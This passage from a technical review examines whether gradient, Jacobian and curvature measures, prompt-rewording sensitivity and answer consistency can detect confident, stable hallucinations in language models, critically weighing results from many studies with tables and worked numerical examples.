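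All of this research compares whole models, so it doesn't refute a claim about individual answers within one model, but it weakens the support that Liew and colleagues draw from it. Their reply to Dinh and colleagues cites positive results from Jiang and colleagues, which came from small image datasets. The pattern did not hold in the larger transformers that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested.

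### Rare facts

Curvature may reflect how often a model saw something more than whether it is true. Liew and colleagues concede that a model may have to memorise rare facts, which would put them in sharp minima and cause EPGS to flag them. They consider these false alarms acceptable where mistakes could do serious harm. A user who asks about an obscure drug interaction might disagree, since EPGS would flag a correct warning just as it would an invented one.

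Research on memorisation suggests that the problem could extend beyond rare facts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that the loss is much sharper around memorised training examples than around others. Merullo and colleagues split a model's weights into components, ranked them by curvature, and removed the lowest-ranked ones to suppress memorisation. Factual recall and arithmetic consistently got worse, but the model could still find facts in a supplied text and reason logically. They conclude that factual recall relies partly on specialised structures that few other tasks use. The evidence is indirect, because they studied components of the weights rather than the curvature of individual answers. Still, it is some evidence against a clean division between broadly supported facts and narrowly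 memorised errors.

### Gradients without flatness

A detector can use parameter gradients without measuring steepness or curvature. In the workshop paper *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) compute the gradient for a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", rather than for the model's own answer. For each layer, they take the gradient with respect to one feed-forward weight matrix, then average these gradients over labelled questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer.

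A small transformer learns to predict the outcome from the cosine similarities between a question's gradients and these averages. Cosine similarity ignores a gradient's size, so two questions whose gradients point the same way look identical to the transformer, however much the gradients differ in size. The method's success therefore doesn't show that small gradients mean correct answers.

The table gives AUROCs for telling correct from incorrect answers on TriviaQA. The probe is a classifier trained on the last layer's hidden states.

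| Model | Confidence | Probe | Semantic entropy | Grad Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Grad Detect ranked first on all 11 models, and it takes about twice as long as an ordinary forward pass, compared with ten times for semantic entropy. But it is trained on labels, unlike confidence and semantic entropy. The probe is the only other trained method, and it did worse than plain confidence on every model, so it may be weak. A probe that used every layer would be a fairer comparison. Kamat and colleagues describe a reference half and a training half of their data but no separate test set, so it is unclear which questions produced these scores.

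Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its results support. In the text, the advantage over semantic entropy is 10 to 12 percentage points of accuracy, but the reported accuracies differ by 3 to 6 points. According to the abstract, the last five layers contain over 97% of the useful signal. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, accuracy was 75.7% with the last five layers, 74.6% with the first five and 76.8% with all layers. The signal is therefore spread throughout the network, and the last layers have only a slight advantage.

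Grad Detect's features depend on the question and not on the answer, so it gives the same score to every answer a model might produce. If a model answers "Canberra" in one sample and "Sydney" in the next, the score doesn't show which is right. Grad Detect predicts whether a model is likely to do well on a question, which is useful for deciding when to look something up. This design may also explain why it can recognise, with 94% to over 99% accuracy, questions that a model will decline to answer, since a gradient for "Unfortunately" is directly related to whether the model is about to refuse.

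An earlier detector used gradients to test whether an output depends on its input. In *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) model the distance between a language model's predicted outputs with and without the source text. They approximate this distance with a Taylor expansion that uses embeddings and first derivatives but no curvature. They report the best results at the time on the hallucination benchmark HADES and on other datasets.

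Their approach resembles what EPGS may be doing when its noise obscures the question. It also gives sensitivity a different meaning, because a small response to the input becomes a reason for suspicion. If a summary would be almost the same without its source document, the model has probably not used the document.

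## Stable errors and answers that ignore the input

A false answer can have low sensitivity either because the model strongly favors it or because the model has stopped using the document or image that the question is about. The GSM8K prompt with zero accuracy and a very large safety margin showed that low-sensitivity errors exist. How much they matter for a detector depends on how common they are.

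### Confident errors about known facts

To exclude errors that come from ignorance, Simhi and colleagues first asked the model each question directly, with three worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing a fact if it consistently gave the correct answer.

They then asked the same questions in two other settings. In the "child" setting, the user wants help with the tricky parts of a big school project. In the "Alice-Bob" setting, two students face a hard test, and Bob, the weaker one, tries to answer Alice's questions. The Alice-Bob prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes. It may also cause errors by having the model play a mediocre student, so the child setting is the cleaner test.

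The team separated certain from uncertain answers using the cut-off that minimised the total number of certain errors and uncertain correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on questions the model could answer were above this cut-off.

Not all of these errors are flat. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability above the cut-off of 0.5. Just above this cut-off, the probability may be split almost evenly between two tokens, where the Jacobian norm is large. The instruction-tuned version's errors are better evidence, because about 20% of them had a probability of at least 0.9.

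Models tended to make confident errors on the same questions in both settings. For the tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions with a confident error in at least one setting had one in both, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size.

A follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), *HACK*, tested whether the models really had the knowledge by steering them, which means shifting their hidden states in a chosen direction while they answer. Steering can help only if the correct answer is already in the model. It reduced errors on known facts by up to 22%, but improved results on unknown facts by less than 8%.

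These errors are both stable and brittle. A change of setting that should not matter turned a correct answer into a wrong one, yet the model gave the wrong answer with high certainty. Neither study computed a Jacobian, but a derivative taken at the child prompt would not show that the direct question gets a different answer.

### How common stable errors are

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted confident errors in five pairs of models, each made up of a base model trained only to predict text and a version of it tuned to follow instructions. They asked the models up to 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The percentages below are calculated from their counts and list the base model first.

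| Model | Share of errors that are confident | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% → 10.5% | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% → 12.8% | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% → 4.9% | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.6% → 4.8% | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% → 16.5% | 3.7% → 23.5% |

Most of the tuned models' errors are still not confident answers, so a confidence score can catch many of them. But about one in ten confident answers is wrong in some of these models, and about one in four in others.

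The team returned to the questions with confident errors and sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7. The tuned models repeated the false answer in 68.4% of cases. If that rate is similar for every model, between 3% and 11% of all errors are both nearly certain and repeatable. Less confident errors can also repeat, so the share of stable errors may be higher.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their own test gives this mixed support. When they gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models, without the usual chat formatting, 49% to 85% of the increase disappeared. The counts also vary between experiments. The tuned Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison and 924 in the formatting test.

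Increasing model size does not seem to reduce stable errors. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Unstable errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Stable errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so the weights are identical in both modes. He drew eight answers to each problem and measured how often two wrong ones agree. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, this collision index is

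$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if five answers are wrong, three giving 12 and two giving 15, the index is $(6+2)/20 = 0.4$.

Turning on reasoning raised the index in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, by a median of 0.133. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487. The result held when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. Reasoning also made errors rarer, but disagreement between samples became a weaker sign of the errors that remained.

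Figures for widely used commercial models are scarcer. Althoubi cites Ding's finding that gpt-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The figure is uncertain because the runs came from students on a graduate course who did not record the model version. Some of the agreement also came from the model's tendency to choose options in certain positions in the list. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) studied a language model deployed on users' devices. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.529 and 0.519 on two tasks.

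### What detectors can still pick up

Tan and colleagues tested detectors separately on stable and unstable errors, mixing each type with an equal number of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets. Both probes were trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Detector | Unstable errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
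| Model's own estimate that the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected stable errors for having zero entropy across samples. A correct answer either ties with such an error, which counts as half a success, or has higher entropy, which counts as a failure. The AUROC is therefore half the share of correct answers with zero entropy, or 0.46 if 8% of correct answers vary. It can exceed 0.5 only if the detector draws new samples or weights them differently.

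The same would happen if the Jacobian norm were tested on errors chosen because their norm is low. A fair test has to include different kinds of errors in the proportions in which they naturally occur.

The probes do better, so hidden states contain information about truth that sampling does not reveal. Huang and colleagues looked for such information with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers. In Mistral-7B, for confident errors and confident correct answers alike, the final token became the top choice only in about the last 15% of layers, and its lead over the runner-up stayed near zero until then. They conclude that the hidden states give no early warning of errors. But the logit lens shows only the token scores that the output matrix produces from a hidden state, while a trained probe can use any direction in that state.

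In those last layers, the wrong token's lead grew past 4 logits. With two candidates, a lead of 4 gives the wrong token a probability of 0.982, so such an error would look very safe based on a norm measured at the output.

A second model helps detect stable errors because models often fail on different questions. Llama-3.1-70B made the same stable error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. Repeatedly perturbing a single model can't provide this evidence.

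### False fixed points

*False Fixed Points* calls the pattern stable miscalibration. The model is confident and wrong, and small disturbances do not dislodge the answer. The paper borrows its picture from control theory, where a feedback loop repeatedly corrects an estimate. A one-dimensional loop shows the idea. Let $e_t$ be the error after step $t$, with

$$e_{t+1} = 0.5\,e_t + 1$$

The loop is very stable because a disturbance halves at every step, but its error settles at 2 from any starting point.

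The false fixed point depends on the constant 1, which is a systematic bias. In the paper's own linear model, the disturbances are random and average zero, so the average error of a stable loop shrinks to zero. That model therefore shows how stability works but does not produce a false fixed point.

The paper also defines a risk index, H-Risk. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix that carries the estimation error from one step to the next, and $\rho$ the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. H-Risk is the product of four quantities, each divided by its value in a reference system:

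- $1/(1-\rho)$, which grows as the loop approaches instability
- the largest stretch of $\Phi$ divided by its smallest
- the sensitivity of the long-run spread of errors
- the size of the estimation error, as it appears in the observations, relative to measurement noise

The paper computes this index only for a simulated two-dimensional linear system. It outlines a version for language models, based on the step Jacobians $J_t$, but leaves calculating it to future work.

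For gpt-4.1-mini, whose Jacobians are not available, the paper substitutes a score based on the model's answers to 532 yes-or-no questions in 11 subject areas. The model answers each question under three separate instructions, which tell it to always answer, to answer cautiously, or to check itself before answering. The score for each question is the standard deviation of the model's stated confidence across the three answers, plus 1 if the answer under the "always answer" instruction was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

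Averaged by subject, the score correlated at 0.71 with how much the self-checking instruction helped. But variation in confidence alone correlated at −0.04, and the plain error rate correlated at 0.85. The useful part of the score thus depends on knowing which answers are wrong, so the score can't replace a Jacobian as a detector. The data also provide another estimate of how common confident errors are. The model got 36.1% of the questions wrong when forced to answer, and 21.1% wrong with high stated confidence, so more than half of its errors were confident.

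A separate experiment tests the reliability proposal much more directly. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the embeddings of a question and divides the movement of the final hidden state by the size of the noise, averaging over 40 draws. This estimates local sensitivity before the softmax. Because the experiment compares only confident answers, it also tests whether sensitivity adds any information beyond confidence.

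| Model | Extra sensitivity of confident errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.2% | −2.8% to +7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +6.1% | −1.0% to +13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.4% | −5.9% to +6.9% |

All three differences are small, and their intervals all include zero. The paper's preset limit for a negligible difference was 10%, and only DeepSeek's interval extends beyond it.

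Two details weaken the conclusion. The paper uses forced answers to sort questions into confidently right and confidently wrong, but it describes forced answers only from gpt-4.1-mini. If it did not sort the questions again for each open model, Llama was tested on questions grouped by whether gpt-4.1-mini got them right. The paper also tested rewordings that keep the meaning, in place of noise. These moved DeepSeek's hidden state by 0.285 for confident correct answers and 0.307 for confident errors, and Qwen's by 0.196 and 0.221. The gaps, about 8% and 13%, are larger than those from noise. The paper still treats them as small, but Qwen's exceeds the paper's own 10% margin.

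Telling the models to check themselves lowered sensitivity for all three but did not remove errors selectively. It cut gpt-4.1-mini's confident errors from 21.1% to 6.4% of questions, but the model then answered only 57% of the questions.

### When the source stops mattering

The questions so far came without source material. When a user supplies a document, an image or a sentence to translate, the answer should depend on it, so low sensitivity to the source is a warning sign. The detector by Hu and colleagues uses this signal.

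Yet a small change to a source can also trigger a hallucination. The two observations seem to conflict, because one links false output with high sensitivity and the other with low sensitivity. A simple model of translation shows how both can hold. Suppose the probability of the next word is a mixture:

$$p = g\,p_{\text{source}} + (1-g)\,p_{\text{habit}}$$

Here $p_{\text{source}}$ is the word's probability based on the sentence being translated, $p_{\text{habit}}$ is its probability based on common phrases in the target language, and $g$ is the weight on the source. The weight is $g = 1/(1+e^{-20x})$, where $x$ describes how familiar the sentence looks. A stray symbol or an odd line break can lower $x$ without changing the sentence's meaning.

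Suppose the correct word has probability 0.9 based on the source and 0.1 based on habit. The fourth column gives the rate at which its probability changes with $x$. The last column gives the drop in its probability if someone replaces the source with a sentence that calls for a different word, which lowers $p_{\text{source}}$ to 0.1.

| State | Weight on source | Probability of correct word | Response to familiarity | Response to content |
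|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached ($x = 0.3$) | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Tipping point ($x = 0$) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Detached ($x = -0.3$) | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Near the tipping point, a meaningless change to the source can push the model into the detached state, where the source hardly matters and the model produces a fluent sentence about something else. The same failure can therefore show high or low sensitivity, depending on the point at which it is measured. An experimenter who alters sources until a translation breaks will find high sensitivity, while one who measures how much finished hallucinations depend on their sources will find low sensitivity.

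The response to small changes in familiarity is 0.04 in both the attached and detached states, so it doesn't distinguish them. The response to a change in content differs between the two states by a factor of 400.

The same test applies to images. A model describing a photograph of a kitchen might mention a kettle that isn't there, because kitchens usually have one. If "kettle" has a probability of 0.70 with the photograph and 0.68 with a blank image, the log of the ratio is 0.03, so the photograph contributed almost nothing to the choice of that word. If "red" has a probability of 0.80 with the photograph and 0.10 with the blank image, the log ratio is 2.08, so the word depends strongly on the photograph.

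A low ratio shows only that a statement doesn't rest on the source. The statement may still be true. Most kitchens do contain a kettle, and a summary of a report on Australia may correctly mention Canberra whether or not the report does. A model can also depend on a document and misread it, so a high ratio doesn't prove that a statement is true.

### Relevant and irrelevant changes

A reliable answer should therefore respond to relevant changes in the input, meaning those that alter the correct answer, and not to others. Replacing 1960 with 1968 in the question about the American election is relevant, but adding "please" is not.

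A total norm adds the two responses together. Suppose that, near one prompt, relevant changes move the embeddings only within a certain set of directions, and irrelevant changes move them only in directions perpendicular to these. If the matrix $P$ keeps the relevant part of any movement and removes the rest, then

$$\lVert J \rVert_F^2 = \lVert JP \rVert_F^2 + \lVert J(I-P) \rVert_F^2$$

Three hypothetical answers show what the sum hides.

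| Behaviour | Relevant part | Irrelevant part | Total norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the source and ignores formatting | 4 | 1 | 4.12 |
| Ignores the source and reacts to formatting | 1 | 4 | 4.12 |
| Ignores both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The models that use the source best and worst have the same Jacobian norm, and a detector that treats low sensitivity as a sign of correctness would favor a model that ignores its input entirely. *False Fixed Points* raises the related possibility that, in its own measurements, confident errors and correct answers may move equally far under noise, but only the correct answers move in directions that distinguish true from false. The experiment recorded only distances, so it can't test this.

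Real embeddings are unlikely to divide so neatly, and nobody can write down $P$ for an arbitrary question. In practice, a tester can make one edit that should change the answer and another that should not, and check both. Someone must still decide which edits are relevant, and that depends on the task: a spelling mistake matters in a proofreading exercise but not in a history question.

A model can respond to every relevant change in its input, ignore every irrelevant one, and still be wrong. For example, a model that has incorrectly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may answer "Paris" when asked about France, and keep answering "Sydney" when the user adds "please" to the question about Australia.

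## Sensitivity to rewording and formatting of prompts

A brittle model may change its answer when a user rephrases a question, inserts a line break or makes a typing error. These changes are more typical of ordinary use than Gaussian noise added to the question's embeddings. Researchers have measured their effects since at least 2021, mostly by comparing answers or accuracy across prompts, without computing derivatives.

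### Example order and formatting

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to label a new one as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four reviews and tried every order of each. Reordering alone made accuracy range from 54% to 93%.

The cause was a bias towards labels that appeared often or late in the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by one negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with "N/A", which should leave the two labels tied, the model still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. With one prompt, the model called too many reviews positive, and requiring a probability of 68% instead of 50% for that label would have brought accuracy to 94%.

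The higher cut-off is equivalent to shifting the gap between the two logits by about 0.75, so it changes the label only for reviews where "Positive" led by less than that. When a prompt shifts the gap by a similar amount for every answer, the size of the original gap is enough to identify the answers at risk of changing, without computing a Jacobian.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the wording of prompts fixed and varied only separators, spaces, capital letters and numbering. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks and recorded the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. On one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.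 In a search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

They also tested whether small edits have gradual effects. For each of 24 tasks, they built 300 chains of three formats, with one small edit between neighbours, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell throughout the chain. Accuracy did so in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. Three accuracies in random order would do so 33.3% of the time, and a random walk, in which each edit helps or hurts independently of the last, would do so half the time. This result is discouraging for any method that extrapolates from a prompt's nearest neighbours, although the test measured accuracy over whole tasks, not single answers.

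### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. When the output had to begin with the right answer to count as correct, 24% of single edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points. When they instead compared the probabilities of the valid options, 11% did.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the task. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method picks the option with the highest probability, even if the model would have written something else. They compared this and other rule-based methods with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

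On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives the judged accuracies a range of 17 points, but 12 values with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so 1.7 is more likely.)

The table shows how closely model rankings agreed between templates, where 1 means an identical order. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

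| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, rules | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions always right or always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not applicable | 0.81 | 88% |

MATH is a useful control because its scoring rules accept equivalent mathematical expressions. The judge made almost no difference there, which supports the argument that rigid scoring inflated the variation elsewhere.

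The human check supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hua and colleagues draw from it. They present it as evidence that templates hardly matter, because 73% of questions across the six benchmarks were either right under every template or wrong under every template. But the other 27% changed with the template, and on GPQA Diamond nearly half of all questions did. Average accuracy can stay steady because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. The critique is therefore convincing about averages and, on most of the benchmarks, about rankings, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable.

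### Flips on individual questions

There appears to be no direct reply to *Flaw or Artifact?*, but Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured what its averages leave out. They rewrote the questions themselves and kept a paraphrase only if it shared less than 80% of its words with the original and passed two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators judged 92% to 98% of about 1,250 question pairs equivalent. The models used deterministic decoding, and the team graded free-form answers, so the grades did not depend on option probabilities.

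These are the results for GPT-4.1. On the two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, an answer could be correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with more than one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

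On SimpleQA, average accuracy fell by less than one point, but the label changed at least once on almost a third of the questions. Some of these changes may come from paraphrases that altered the meaning, and others from rounding errors. Running the original question several times would show how many changes to expect from rounding alone.

Results for newer models depend heavily on the kind of edit. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's performance dropped more than ten times as much with word-level changes as with paraphrases. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found with Gemma3-12B that averages can also hide differences between kinds of paraphrase.

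*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within 2 points of their usual accuracy on 1,037 law-school admission questions, whether they received no special prompt, an expert persona or a fixed format. But both models scored about 98%. At that accuracy, changing the prompt could switch at most about 4% of answers between right and wrong, so the test could not have revealed much brittleness.

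*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 in "thinking" mode lost an average of 14.7 points when prompts contained simulated keyboard errors, more than any other frontier configuration tested. Its accuracy on clean text was almost the same in thinking and standard modes. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen3 models more consistent under paraphrase, so reasoning may help with rewording but hurt with typing errors. However, the two studies used different models, and the GPT-5.4 test had a sample size of only 100.

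*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of legal rules, reports a bias in GPT-5.4 similar to the one Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. When the prompt contained worked examples, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in one task. About half of the correct answers were "yes", so its accuracy can't have been much above 50%. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time, and its accuracy was 92.9%.

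### Why a derivative can miss a rewording

A one-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Let $x$ be the distance from the original prompt towards a paraphrase at $x = 1$, and let $p$ be the probability of the original answer. Compare two questions:

$$p_A(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{40(x - 0.5)}}, \qquad p_B(x) = 0.9 - 0.2x$$

| Question | Probability at the prompt | Slope at the prompt | Probability at the paraphrase |
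|---|---|---|---|
| A | almost 1 | −0.00000008 | almost 0 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The derivative is millions of times larger for B, but only A's answer changes. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 wouldn't reveal the step in A, which lies 50 standard deviations away. A correct model needed a similar step in the earlier example of the two American elections, but here the step is a fault because both prompts have the same meaning.

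In a real model, a rewording also moves many embeddings at once. Suppose a paraphrase replaces 20 tokens in a 50-token prompt with 4,000-dimensional embeddings of length 1. If each new embedding is perpendicular to the one it replaces, the prompt moves a distance of $\sqrt{20 \times 2} \approx 6.3$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the level Wen and colleagues used to find weak reasoning steps, moves the prompt about 0.45. This movement is spread over 200,000 directions, so the noise typically moves the prompt only 0.001 along the line towards the paraphrase.

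Adding noise to the embeddings therefore measures the model's average response over directions that mostly match no rewording. A large response along the few directions that paraphrases take would barely change that average. Adding or removing a word also shifts the position of every later token, which no small change in the embeddings can reproduce.

### Comparing gradients with prompt sensitivity

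No published study appears to have measured both a local score (based on gradients, the Jacobian or noise) and how often answers change under paraphrase on the same questions, so it is not known whether the two are correlated. *False Fixed Points* measured how far noise and rewordings moved hidden states, but not how often the answers changed. Liu and colleagues found that prompts chosen for accuracy and a large Token Constraint Bound were more robust to rewording, but they compared ways of choosing prompts, not individual questions.

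The closest attempt is by Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and $p$ is the probability of the correct option, a first-order approximation gives

$$|\Delta \log p| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

The right-hand side, which Liu and Chu call an upper bound, is one only while the approximation holds. For question A above, it equals 0.00000008, but the log-probability falls by 20.

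They computed this quantity for 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. They compared it with PromptSensiScore, the share of template pairs with one right and one wrong answer, averaged over questions. For example, if a model answers a question correctly under 9 of the 12 templates, 27 of the 66 pairs have one right and one wrong answer, so the question scores 0.41.

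Within each family of models, a larger bound went with a higher PromptSensiScore. The evidence is weak, because three of the families contain only three models each and the fourth contains two, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. It also compares whole models, so it can't show which questions are likely to get a different answer when the prompt is reworded or reformatted.

The distance between the two prompts' hidden states may be more informative than the gradient it is multiplied by in the bound. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer while the distance grew from near 0 to about 70, and Liu and Chu identify the distance as the main driver of the bound. But measuring it requires running the second prompt, after which one can compare the two answers directly.

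In another experiment, they overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's and let the model continue. On Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 three-quarters of the way through. A difference of 2.49 means that the correct option was about 12 times as likely under one prompt as under the other. Some reduction is almost inevitable, since the intervention makes the two runs partly identical.

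Gradients can still help find words worth changing. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies models that score answers and are used to train other models. Its procedure uses embedding gradients to find the five most influential positions in each of two competing answers, and GPT-4o then rewrites the text there without changing its meaning. This repeats until the reward model prefers the other answer, for at most 15 rounds. The procedure shows where to edit an answer but doesn't rank answers by how easily they flip. A test of that kind of ranking could build on the dataset in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), which poses the task of predicting which slight variations of a prompt will get a correct answer.

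### Are consistent answers correct?

Researchers can also measure consistency directly by rewording a question and checking whether the answer stays the same. As with repeated runs, if the answers disagree, at least one is wrong. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) points out that consistent answers are not necessarily correct. Agreement may still make an answer more likely to be right.

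*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compares several versions of this idea on 16 models. Repeated sampling reuses the same question, and paraphrasing rewords it. The paper's own method, C3, adds an irrelevant sentence on a related topic before the original question. For a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, the added sentence mentions tourists at an ancient castle. C3 draws 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, then scores how similar the two sets are. The table gives average AUROCs for detecting correct answers.

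| Benchmark | Repeated sampling | Paraphrasing | Added sentence (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

Consistency across paraphrases predicted correctness better than chance on every benchmark, but always slightly worse than consistency across repeated answers to the same question. Wu and colleagues suspect that automatic paraphrases sometimes change the question's meaning. C3 avoids this problem and beat repeated sampling by 0.015 to 0.079, so changing the context seems to provide information that repeated sampling doesn't.

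Part of C3's score may still reflect ordinary disagreement between samples. If the model's answers vary widely, two sets of 30 will differ by chance even when the added sentence has no effect. Comparing two sets drawn from the unchanged prompt would show how much of the AUROC comes from this chance variation.

Wu and colleagues also identify questions that models answer consistently but wrongly. A notable cluster is in MMLU statistics, where every method did poorly. They define the group using median scores, so its size is not an error rate. Faghih and colleagues' results do bound how often consistent answers are wrong. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 kept the same label under every wording for 70.3% of questions. It answered only 38.3% correctly in their original wording, so at least 32.0% of all questions had a stable label other than "correct".

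Some of those labels are refusals. In a smaller test on SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 declined to answer 10.6% of questions. At that rate, at least 21% of all questions, or 30% of those with a stable label, would be wrong under every wording, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer each time. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of questions right in the original wording, so at most 6% can be wrong under every wording. A consistent answer is therefore less trustworthy when the questions are harder for the model.

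Faghih and colleagues also asked models to write their own paraphrases before answering SimpleQA questions. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, and its share of wrong answers barely changed. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often.

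## Training models to be less sensitive

Most studies so far have examined models after training, so a third factor could explain any link between sensitivity and error. For instance, a model may have both low sensitivity and correct answers on facts that appear often in its training data. Training a model to be less sensitive is a stronger test, because it should reduce hallucination if low sensitivity itself makes a model reliable.

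Hallucination rates can be compared fairly only between equally capable models. Kalai and colleagues argue that models hallucinate partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so a model that merely guesses less can look more truthful. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. After further training, it answers only 70 and gets 55 right. Its wrong answers fall from 40 to 15, but it also gives fewer correct answers.

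Even if training a model to be less sensitive failed to reduce its errors, sensitivity could still help detect them. High sensitivity could be a sign of poorly learned facts without causing the errors, in which case training the model to have low sensitivity on every input might remove the sign and leave the errors.

### Penalising the Jacobian

The most direct intervention adds the squared Jacobian norm to the training loss:

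$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \lVert J \rVert_F^2$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours flatness. Computing the Jacobian norm exactly takes one backward pass for each output, so a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need 100,000 passes per prediction.

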